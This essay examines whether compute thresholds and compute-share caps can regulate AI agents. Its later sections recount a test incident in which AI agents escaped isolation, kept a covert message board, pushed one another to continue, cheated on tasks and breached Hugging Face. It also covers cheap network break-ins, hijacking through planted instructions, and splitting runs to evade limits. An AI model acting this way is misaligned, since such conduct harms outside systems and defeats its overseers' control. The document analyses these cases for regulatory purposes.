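David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill almost immediately. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he added that small firms would find the costs harder to absorb than large ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs used to train leading models.

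The framework's size test answers much of the first objection. A startup that spends $25 million on a training run of 10^25 FLOP and earns $50 million a year would have no duties under the framework. Sacks did say "eventually", and he has a point, because a fixed revenue test will cover more companies as the industry grows. But a company with half a billion dollars in AI revenue can afford to write a safety framework.

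His figure of 10^27 FLOP is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's account. Both could be right if the largest models take 10^27 FLOP to train and some others at or near the frontier take a tenth of that or less. In that case, training compute is a poor guide to which models are at the frontier, and a threshold set just below the compute used for the largest models would exempt some models with similar capabilities.

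Sacks's claim that 10^25 would cover models far from the frontier is better supported. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took almost four times that much compute. Anthropic could both gain and lose from the lower threshold. Rules with fixed costs favour established companies, as Sacks argues, but McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most, because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors and would therefore have more models between 10^25 and 10^26.

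On balance, Anthropic has the stronger argument, as long as the size test stays and crossing the threshold leads only to scrutiny. But the lower threshold will become outdated too. If 10^26 was right in October 2023, and training efficiency improves threefold each year, then 10^25 was right at the end of 2025, six months before Anthropic proposed it. The framework acknowledges that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

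To set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a regulator also needs some idea of what models trained with that much compute can do, which it can only get by testing them. Counting operations was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The company-size test is easier to apply because companies already keep accounts of their revenue and research spending.

### Revising the threshold or adjusting for efficiency

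A legislature could account for the drift by writing a schedule into the law that cuts the threshold to a third of its previous value each year. A threshold of 10^26 in 2027 would become 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2031. The regulator would have to know the rate of improvement in advance, and errors would compound each year. After four years, the threshold would be about five times too low if the true rate were twofold a year, or 16 times too high if it were sixfold.

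A threshold lowered to keep up with better methods would also start to cover small developers. At October 2026 rental prices, a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million to $4 million, which a modest startup can afford. Sacks's complaint would therefore be much stronger by 2031. Legislators could keep exempting small companies, but by then a small company might be able to train a model as dangerous as the one that prompted the law.

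Regular review avoids relying on a fixed forecast. California's annual review could work this way if the Legislature acted on it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' panel would do the same for a ceiling. Reviewers would measure how much less compute the newest models need for the same performance, and the answer would depend on what they tested. Patel and Han used easy multiple-choice questions. An agent's ability to break into a company's network might improve much faster or slower than its performance on such questions, and the only way to find out is to put agents in realistic networks and watch what they do. The regulator would then need to know a fair amount about the environment, which Osogami hoped using compute would avoid.

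Hooker suggested a relative threshold, which would cover a fixed share of each year's models, such as the top 5% by training compute. The regulator wouldn't need forecasts or capability tests, but it would need the training totals of every model in the comparison, and developers keep most of those secret. A relative threshold also wouldn't cover a larger share of models if more of them became dangerous. If the top 40% became able to help an amateur build a biological weapon, the threshold would still cover only the top 5%.

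A more ambitious approach is to adjust for efficiency by replacing the raw count C with m × C, where m is how many times as much compute an older standard recipe would need to match the developer's recipe. The hacking model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^26 if its methods were 20 times as efficient as the standard. Estimating m requires training models with both recipes at several sizes, much as Patel and Han did, and assuming that the ratio holds for runs a million times larger. The developer would also have to show the regulator its methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Raw compute is appealing partly because a regulator could estimate it from a cloud company's bill without seeing those methods.

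Pachocki would rather have the laboratories compare pretraining loss, set common limits on it, and agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because a more efficient method lowers the loss even if the FLOP total stays the same. But as Mowshowitz notes, scores from different companies are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. A regulator would need a common body of secret test text and a way to make sure nobody had trained on it.

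Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who also co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Reinforcement learning is also how developers turn a language model into a capable agent, so a limit on loss could push them towards the systems that a regulator of agents most wants to examine.

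## Whether inference compute can be counted and limited

A limit on training compute or pretraining loss doesn't account for the compute used to run the finished model. A model that fails to solve a problem in a minute may well solve it if allowed to run for a week. This omission is Osogami's main complaint about existing thresholds, which he says "obviously fail to regulate" agents that get much of their reasoning ability from inference compute.

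The natural fix is to add a second threshold for inference compute. Osogami considers this and gives four reasons why it would be insufficient for advanced agents. The strength of those reasons depends on what agents use the compute for and how much they need.

### How an agent gains ability while it runs

An agent can reason for longer before it acts by writing out intermediate steps, which it can then build on or correct. A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a hundred-token answer takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes about a thousand times as much compute.

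An agent can also search over plans. With five options at each of six steps, it has 5^6 = 15,625 possible plans, usually too many to work through in detail. Monte Carlo tree search, the method in most of Osogami's examples, picks a promising opening, tries a continuation partly at random, scores the result and uses the score to decide where to look next. With more compute, the agent can try more continuations, which makes its scores more reliable.

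The simplest approach is to try again. If an agent solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 300 real problems from open-source software projects. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which used more capable models, solved 43% in a single attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would be expected to solve 82% after only ten attempts. The real improvement was much slower because the model solved some problems on almost any attempt and others hardly ever.

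Repeated attempts also need a good way to pick out the successful one. The software problems came with tests that could do this. Brown and colleagues found that on mathematics word problems without such a check, choosing the most common answer stopped improving results after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts produced correct answers to more of the problems. An agent trying to get into a computer network has such a check because it can tell whether it got in.

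Finally, an operator can run many copies at once and have them divide the work or check one another. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion agents, an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

### Ten thousand agents or a billion chat users

The easiest inference threshold to imagine is one on a company's total inference compute. In September 2026, OpenAI used agents running an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000, and they took about 88 hours.

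To estimate the compute, assume that the model has 10^11 active parameters and that each agent produced 50 tokens a second throughout. Both figures are assumptions, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. The agents would then have produced

10,000 × 50 × 88 × 3,600 ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 tokens

At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that comes to about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A chat service might run a model of the same size for a billion people, each using 10,000 tokens a day.

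| | Agents, 88 hours | Chat service, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.6 × 10^11 | 10^13 |
| Total FLOP | 3.2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^24 |
| FLOP per agent or user | 3.2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Times below 10^26 FLOP | About 3,000 | 50 |

The chat service would use as much compute in 23 minutes as all the agents used in total, and it would pass 10^26 FLOP in 50 days. A threshold on total inference would cover a service that mostly drafts emails and answers homework questions, but not the agents that solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

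The estimate for the agents is probably too low, because agents read a lot of text as well as writing it. At October 2026 rental prices, the estimated 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP would cost only about $60,000, but ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, says OpenAI put the compute cost in the millions of dollars. Even $10 million would buy only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier for training, which is a twentieth of 10^26 and less than the chat service would use in three days.

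A limit on each run would separate the two cases much better, since one agent used about 1,600 times as much compute as a chat user does in a day. Each of the mathematics agents would exceed a limit of 10^17 FLOP per run many times over, and no ordinary chat would come near it. At the assumed speed, an agent would reach that limit in a little under three hours, so an agent that spent an afternoon reconciling a company's accounts would exceed it too.

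### A break-in for $168

Dangerous runs can be small. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the most difficult one so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company with strong security. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for the model to find, but the institute planted none in this one. The models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

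| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A real company would probably be harder to break into, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The public also uses these models with the safeguards on.

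Even so, $168 is an ordinary amount for a business to spend on an agent. Spent entirely on renting H100 chips at $2.74 an hour, it would buy about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, which the chat service would use in four seconds. No threshold on a company's total inference could identify a run of that size. The limit of 10^17 FLOP per run might, because one agent producing 50 tokens a second for 15.4 hours would use about 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP. Osogami mostly objects that such a limit wouldn't work.

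### Osogami's four objections

Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute. They have studied only a few ways of using inference compute, and the results depend heavily on the task and the model. In the Zero Energy results, for example, a limit equivalent to $300 of usage would have stopped GPT-6 Astra's typical run but allowed the typical run of its more capable successor. No amount of compute in the test was enough for GPT-5.6 Sol.

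Regulators could answer this by testing each model and setting its limit separately, but they would have to repeat the tests often. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a science exam for about 30 cents a question, and that less than 18 months later a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

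The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of hacking may not fall at the same rate. If it did, the $168 break-in would cost about $13 after a year and $1 after two.

The price of inference can fall even if the FLOP used stay the same, because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Roodman and Bye say that the price of thought has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. If that is a ratio of growth rates, compute got about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and other factors cut the price of thought by a further factor of about 8.5 a year. If most of that came from models that need fewer operations, a limit in FLOP would become ten times too loose in little more than a year. A training threshold goes out of date more slowly, even on the higher estimates for training efficiency.

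Osogami's second objection is that separate parties can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about one another. Each extra run makes it more likely that one of them finds the best solution. It also makes it more likely that one finds a loophole, a solution that scores well by violating a constraint that mattered. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same purchasing agent, every run stays under 10^17 FLOP, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a damaging loophole. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

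1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A company that hosts a model could add up its customers' runs, but nobody can see the total for an open model that anyone can download. A limit on each run could still help if longer runs were more likely to go wrong. Regulators take a similar approach to cars and medicines, whose small risks also add up over millions of users, by requiring a low failure rate per use. But a per-run limit couldn't keep the total risk below a fixed level without some control over the number of runs.

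The third objection is harder to answer. It is unclear where a run ends, because an agent can store its results and the same agent or another one can pick them up later. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check. The work could be counted as a single run of 105 hours or as two runs by two models. OpenAI also published the proof. If another company's agent reads it and uses the method, a regulator would have to decide whether to add 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP to that agent's count.

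An operator could use the same ambiguity to evade the limit. The 15.4-hour break-in takes 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP on the assumptions above, so an operator could stay under the limit by dividing it into six runs, each of which saves notes for the next. A regulator could require each run's count to include the compute used to produce any notes it reads. But agents constantly read documents that other agents helped to write, so within a few months nearly every document would carry a large inherited total. The regulator would then have to judge from the content of the agent's work which stored results mattered.

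Finally, Osogami points out that an agent which keeps learning can come to do a task with far less compute than it first needed. Suppose an agent searches through 10 million tokens to find a good way of settling a type of insurance claim, using 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Its operator then trains the model on the successful steps, and next time the agent needs only 1,000 tokens, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The agent is just as able to settle these claims as before, but the compute the regulator measures has fallen to a ten-thousandth of what it was.

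The training that makes this possible can also take little compute. Training on 10 million tokens of worked examples takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than a ten-millionth of California's threshold. The operator could repeat this every week for years without noticeably changing the training total. A rule that covered both training and inference would have the same problem, because neither uses much compute after the first search.

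The last two objections are the most damaging. More measurement cannot determine where a run ends, and once an agent has learned a skill, the compute it uses is a poor indicator of what it can do. The other objections are easier to answer, because better research could produce scaling laws for inference and a large provider can add up parallel runs on its own machines.

### Counting compute by purpose

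A regulator can avoid these problems by classifying all the compute a developer uses each month by purpose, instead of measuring individual runs. It then does not have to decide whether two sessions were one run. If a developer's agents spend a week finding better training methods and another week teaching them to a new model, both weeks count as research.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every workload, recording its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account that started it. For research workloads, the log would also point to the code, the data, and any agents the job started. The company would convert the different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the workloads into categories using a mixture of AI and human judgement. It would then publish each category's share of compute,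 perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

Their example of such a disclosure looks like this:

| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count the 2% as capabilities work, for a total of 66%. This addresses part of Osogami's last objection, because an answer to a customer counts as research once the company trains on it.

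The rest is harder to sort. OpenAI described its work on the Millennium Prize problems as an evaluation of its internal model, but the work could also be called mathematics or, if the company later trained a model on the proofs, the production of training data. Dean and Larsen would count work as capabilities research if it makes models even slightly more capable, even when it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult. Companies might also leave out compute they use on other people's machines, and Dean and Larsen warn that both this and misclassification can happen without any intent to deceive. They think the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%.

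Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested a way to avoid some of the sorting. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work. They would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, so a company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether each project was really about safety.

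### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill along these lines, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. From April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research and development. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), research and development includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The compute used by ten thousand agents looking for better training methods would therefore count towards the cap, even though it would add very little towards a threshold on total inference.

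The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI, Require Monthly Safety* (2026) quotes Becker as saying that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories. Under the bill's deployment lag, a developer couldn't use a model to automate AI research for some time after last changing its weights, but could still train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves the length of the lag and the percentage for the cap blank.

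Proposed California legislation would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among risk reduction, research and customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The state's Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits. Congress may block these measures, since a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

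Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, but one of their criticisms is that it lets each developer choose how to count operations. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research, where they run at 40% of peak speed, and half for customers, where they run at 20%. Research takes 50% of the compute if operations are counted as though the chips ran at full speed, but 40 / (40 + 20), or 67%, if only the operations actually performed are counted. The company would therefore comply with a 60% cap on research under the first method and violate it under the second. Legislators could fix this by requiring a single method, such as chip-hours converted to operations at published rates.

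Independent verification of the compute reports would also start late, in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit. Cloud bills could reveal a developer's total compute but not what the chips were doing, so purpose is much harder to check from outside than training compute. Exempting models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold creates another gap, because training methods keep improving and a developer could use smaller, newer models for its research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising that exemption.

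Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but also reports that Roon, who works at OpenAI, is worried about caps set as a fraction of compute. One reason to worry is that a company can do more research under the same cap by buying more chips. In an example from Dean and Larsen, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. After that cut, a company whose total compute doubled every year would return to its original amount of research in about 21 months. A regulator could lower the percentage as the total grew, and the bill's review process seems to allow that.

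### What a research cap leaves out

SB 27 addresses the pace of development but does very little about the danger of an agent already in use. Its cap excludes compute used to serve customers. If a customer used an agent to break into a company's network for $168, the developer would log that run as customer use, along with harmless requests. The deployment lag doesn't help either, because a developer could sell access to a new model on the first day.

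The cap may even increase the number of agents in use. In the same example from Dean and Larsen, the share of compute for customers rises from 19% to 51% as the share for research falls. A developer that has bought chips and can't use them for research will want to rent them out, probably at lower prices. Accepting more agents in exchange for less research is reasonable if the main danger is AI systems that build better AI systems faster than people can check them, but it is a poor trade if the main danger is a large number of cheap agents that already exist.

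Slower development would still give some indirect protection. If more capable hacking agents arrived a year later, companies would have another year to repair their networks. The lag would also delay when a new model could interfere with the research that produces its successor. But the lag under SB 27 doesn't restrict testing, which can also go wrong. Focal News reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor tests in which experimental models escaped its control and breached Hugging Face and other systems.

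For deployed agents, the logs might be more useful than the cap. Dean and Larsen want the logs to record which account used which model and how many tokens it took, so that a provider could notice a new customer who suddenly started ten thousand agents and ask what they were for. The provider wouldn't notice the $168 run this way. That run used 2.8 million tokens on the assumptions above, and its log entry would look the same if the agent had spent those 15 hours checking invoices.

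## Whether compute tracks the danger an agent poses

Neither training compute nor inference compute distinguishes an agent that breaks into a network from one that checks invoices. A regulator could accept this if agents with similar compute rarely differed so much in danger. Such differences are probably common, because the danger depends so much on what people connect the model to.

### One model in four settings

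Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that hosts online shops wants to use it to clear old records out of the shops' databases.

Suppose an employee asks the model in a chat window for a command that deletes old records, and the model mistakenly writes one that would delete every record. Nothing happens unless the employee runs it. With read-only tools, the model could search the database and the web by itself and recommend the same command in a report, but it couldn't delete anything. With network access and an administrator's password, it would run the command itself. The company could also start 300 copies, give each one the password to a different shop's database, and let them share notes on which commands work.

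With made-up but reasonable token counts, the settings compare like this:

| Setting | Tokens per run | FLOP per run | Effect of the faulty command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 | None, if the employee notices |
| Read-only tools | 5 million | 10^18 | None, if the employee notices |
| Network access and a password | 20,000 | 4 × 10^15 | One shop loses its records |
| 300 copies that share notes | 20,000 each | 4 × 10^15 each | Up to 300 shops lose their records |

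Training compute is the same in every row, so the EU's presumption applies to the model in all four settings, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply in none.

A limit on each run does worse. If the limit were 10^17 FLOP, only the agent with read-only tools would exceed it, because reading a whole database takes far more tokens than deleting one. Adding up the runs doesn't help much either, because the 300 copies together use 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about as much as the read-only agent.

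That agent could still leak a customer's details, because it has to send out a web page's address to open the page, and it could put the details in the address.

### Where the danger comes from

One rough way to separate the sources of danger is to write the expected harm from an agent as a product:

H = n × a × s × u × d

Here *n* is the number of runs, *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something harmful in a run, *s* is the chance that the attempt would succeed if nobody intervened, *u* is the chance that nobody stops it in time, and *d* is the damage if it succeeds. Goals mostly affect *a*, and access affects *s* and *d*. Safeguards can lower *a* or *u*. An agent that works for days without supervision has a high *u*.

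Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times a month, with a = 1/1,000, s = 1/2, u = 1/5 and d = $1 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a month. More training compute raises s most directly, but s is a probability and can't exceed 1, so raising it could at most double the expected harm. Running ten times as many copies would multiply the expected harm by ten, and so would giving the agent access to a system worth ten times as much.

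The best reply is that compute also affects the other terms. A more capable agent may find ways to evade the people supervising it. Capable models also tend to get more access and more users, since people have little reason to give an administrator's password to a model that can't write a working command. Training compute may therefore track danger better than its direct effect on s would suggest. But much of that correlation depends on people's choices about access and supervision, which can change quickly while training compute stays the same.

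Copies of one model also tend to fail together, and the expected loss doesn't reflect this. If each of the 300 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping its database, the expected loss is 0.3 databases. If the failures are independent, the company has a 26% chance of losing at least one database and will rarely lose more than two. If all the copies fail on the same trigger, such as a software update that changes what the command does, there is a 0.1% chance that all 300 shops lose their records on the same day. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the shared failure is much worse for anyone mainly concerned with catastrophe.

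An agent's goals can also change after training, if someone hijacks it by planting instructions in the text it reads. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that connected one of these DeepSeek models to its email would have faced a higher risk of hijacking than with a similar OpenAI or Anthropic model, and the law would not have covered the model it used.

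### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The test was meant to measure how well the models could attack software, so OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks.

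The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, though they could install software packages through an internal service.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports what the company's investigation found. Agents running on the unreleased model used the package service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. An internal team had seen signs of both in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't understand what had been happening. They rebuilt the service, unintentionally wiping the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, ran code on dozens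 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) puts the number at about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 25 seconds over the five days. The agents reached five customer datasets that appeared to relate to the test, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it shipped.

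OpenAI had started with a setup close to the read-only agent in the earlier example and ended up with agents that had passwords and worked as a group. The four settings are therefore less separate than the table suggests. An operator decides what access an agent starts with, but a capable agent may gain more. This counts in favour of compute thresholds, since a weak model is much more likely to stay in the setting its operator chose.

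However, the two models involved behaved differently, even though OpenAI describes the unreleased one as "comparable in scale" to the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. The unreleased model drove the break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The unreleased model was more capable, which may explain the difference, but then compute would have failed as a proxy for capability. This comparison is uncertain because "scale" may not mean training compute.

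What the model learned in training may have mattered more than how much training it had. During a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, OpenAI found that agents were increasingly probing off-limits systems and passing data to one another without permission. The training rewarded some of the probing. A FLOP total counts operations the same way whether they reinforce cheating or discourage it.

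Agents that had finished training also behaved differently. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the message board and declined to take part, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical" and "We won't." At least some of these agents presumably ran on the same model, and so had identical training compute.

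The tasks themselves contributed to the incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but many kept going for days because the public version of the test also checks how an agent found its answer, and they assumed that OpenAI's version did too. It didn't, so the later attacks gained them nothing. A regulator could not have predicted this from the model's training compute, or even from a good test of its hacking ability.

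Inference compute was more informative. OpenAI found that agents using extremely high reasoning effort drove most of the incident, and that some agents tried riskier things as they reasoned for longer. This is evidence for monitoring how much compute an agent uses while it runs. But the agents also pooled work and computing power from runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, which is close to Osogami's concern about limits on single runs.

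After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. In the formula above, that is a hundredfold cut in *a*, with no change to training compute. OpenAI also says that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

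OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test systems, so an outside check is useful. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's account, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three organisations published on the same day. OpenAI does accept a good share of the blame. According to CyberScoop, its technical report concludes that alignment (whether a model pursues the goals people intended) failed as much as security did.

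### Why California may not have required a report

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it may not have required OpenAI to report this one. People have offered two explanations, and only one is about compute.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, blame the definition of a reportable incident. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe as the law defines it. Nobody was hurt in July, and the financial damage was limited. The remaining category doesn't require harm, but it has several conditions that an incident must meet together:

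- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The way it happened demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the July incident arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They find deception harder to establish, since the agents may simply have used every means available. The catastrophic-risk condition looked hardest to satisfy, and they conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

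They were writing in July, before OpenAI published its full account, and that account makes the case for mandatory reporting somewhat stronger. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that the capabilities of today's models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Having said this, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the incident showed no increase in catastrophic risk. Whether the agents' actions count as deception under the law is still open to dispute. They forged credentials, which deceives a computer system, but a lawyer could argue that the law means deceiving the people who run it.

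Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blames the threshold of 10^26 operations, an explanation he attributes to California's own review of its AI rules. The law partly supports this explanation. Developers must report incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models, in the words of Morrison Foerster's (2025) summary, and a frontier model is one above the threshold. The model doesn't have to be on sale, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train one, according to the National Law Review.

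An incident therefore has to pass two separate tests before a developer must report it:

| | Model above 10^26 operations | Model at or below 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Current definition of an incident | Arguably no report | No report |
| Wider definition that covers break-ins without injury | Report | No report |

OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show whether the unreleased model was above or below the threshold. If it was below, McCandlish is right about that model, and the definition of an incident didn't matter. If it was above, the definition was the only obstacle to a report. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have covered a model between the two figures, but that alone probably wouldn't have produced a report.

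A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws ask for little more than the date and a brief summary, while OpenAI voluntarily published far more. The authorities also had powers that don't depend on compute. WIRED reported that the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

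### What California's review recommends

California's Government Operations Agency released its review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November after consulting four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to report more kinds of safety incident. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

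Wider incident reporting would address Arnold and Llerena's complaint. Baseline standards for every company would address McCandlish's complaint about the 10^26 threshold by making less depend on it, though the governor's list gives no new compute figure to replace it. The state would still have to decide how much testing each company should face, and it could well use training compute again to decide which companies have lighter or heavier duties.

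Testing before release is the recommendation that best fits what happened in July, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the break-in. The shutdown power would have done little here, though it got more attention and made the headline of LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Hugging Face had already contained the attack by 20 July, when OpenAI connected it to its own models, and a state can't order a company to stop a test that neither of them knows has gone wrong. The power would be useful in a case like this only if the company had good internal monitoring and a duty to report early signs such as the ones OpenAI's staff saw in May.

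### What a filter can leave to later scrutiny

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a filter to select developers and models for closer examination. Examiners can then ask about access, safeguards and goals.

The July incident gives this defence some support. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI. So the threshold probably covered the right company nine months before the break-in, but the scrutiny that should have followed failed.

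SB 53 was meant to work through such scrutiny. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about risk, with companies designing and disclosing their own precautions and government bodies verifying their claims. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If an assessment had covered the ExploitGym tests, someone might have asked why they weren't being monitored.

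But a company can shape what goes into its own assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law bases a reporting duty on a risk assessment but sets no minimum standard for it, the company has a reason to do the assessment less thoroughly or skip it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly analysis. A compute threshold is a crude filter, and it is much easier to defend when a thorough assessment follows it.

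The defence also works better for some dangers than for others. Even a fairly weak model can delete a database by mistake if it has an administrator's password. Breaking out of a test environment takes skill, and training compute is at least a rough guide to skill. A compute filter is therefore better suited to agents that might take access they were not given than to agents that misuse the access people gave them. Extreme risks are more likely to involve taking access, so someone worried about them has a reason to keep the filter, but not to assume that models below the threshold are safe. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July models soon, and better methods may let some developers get there with less compute.

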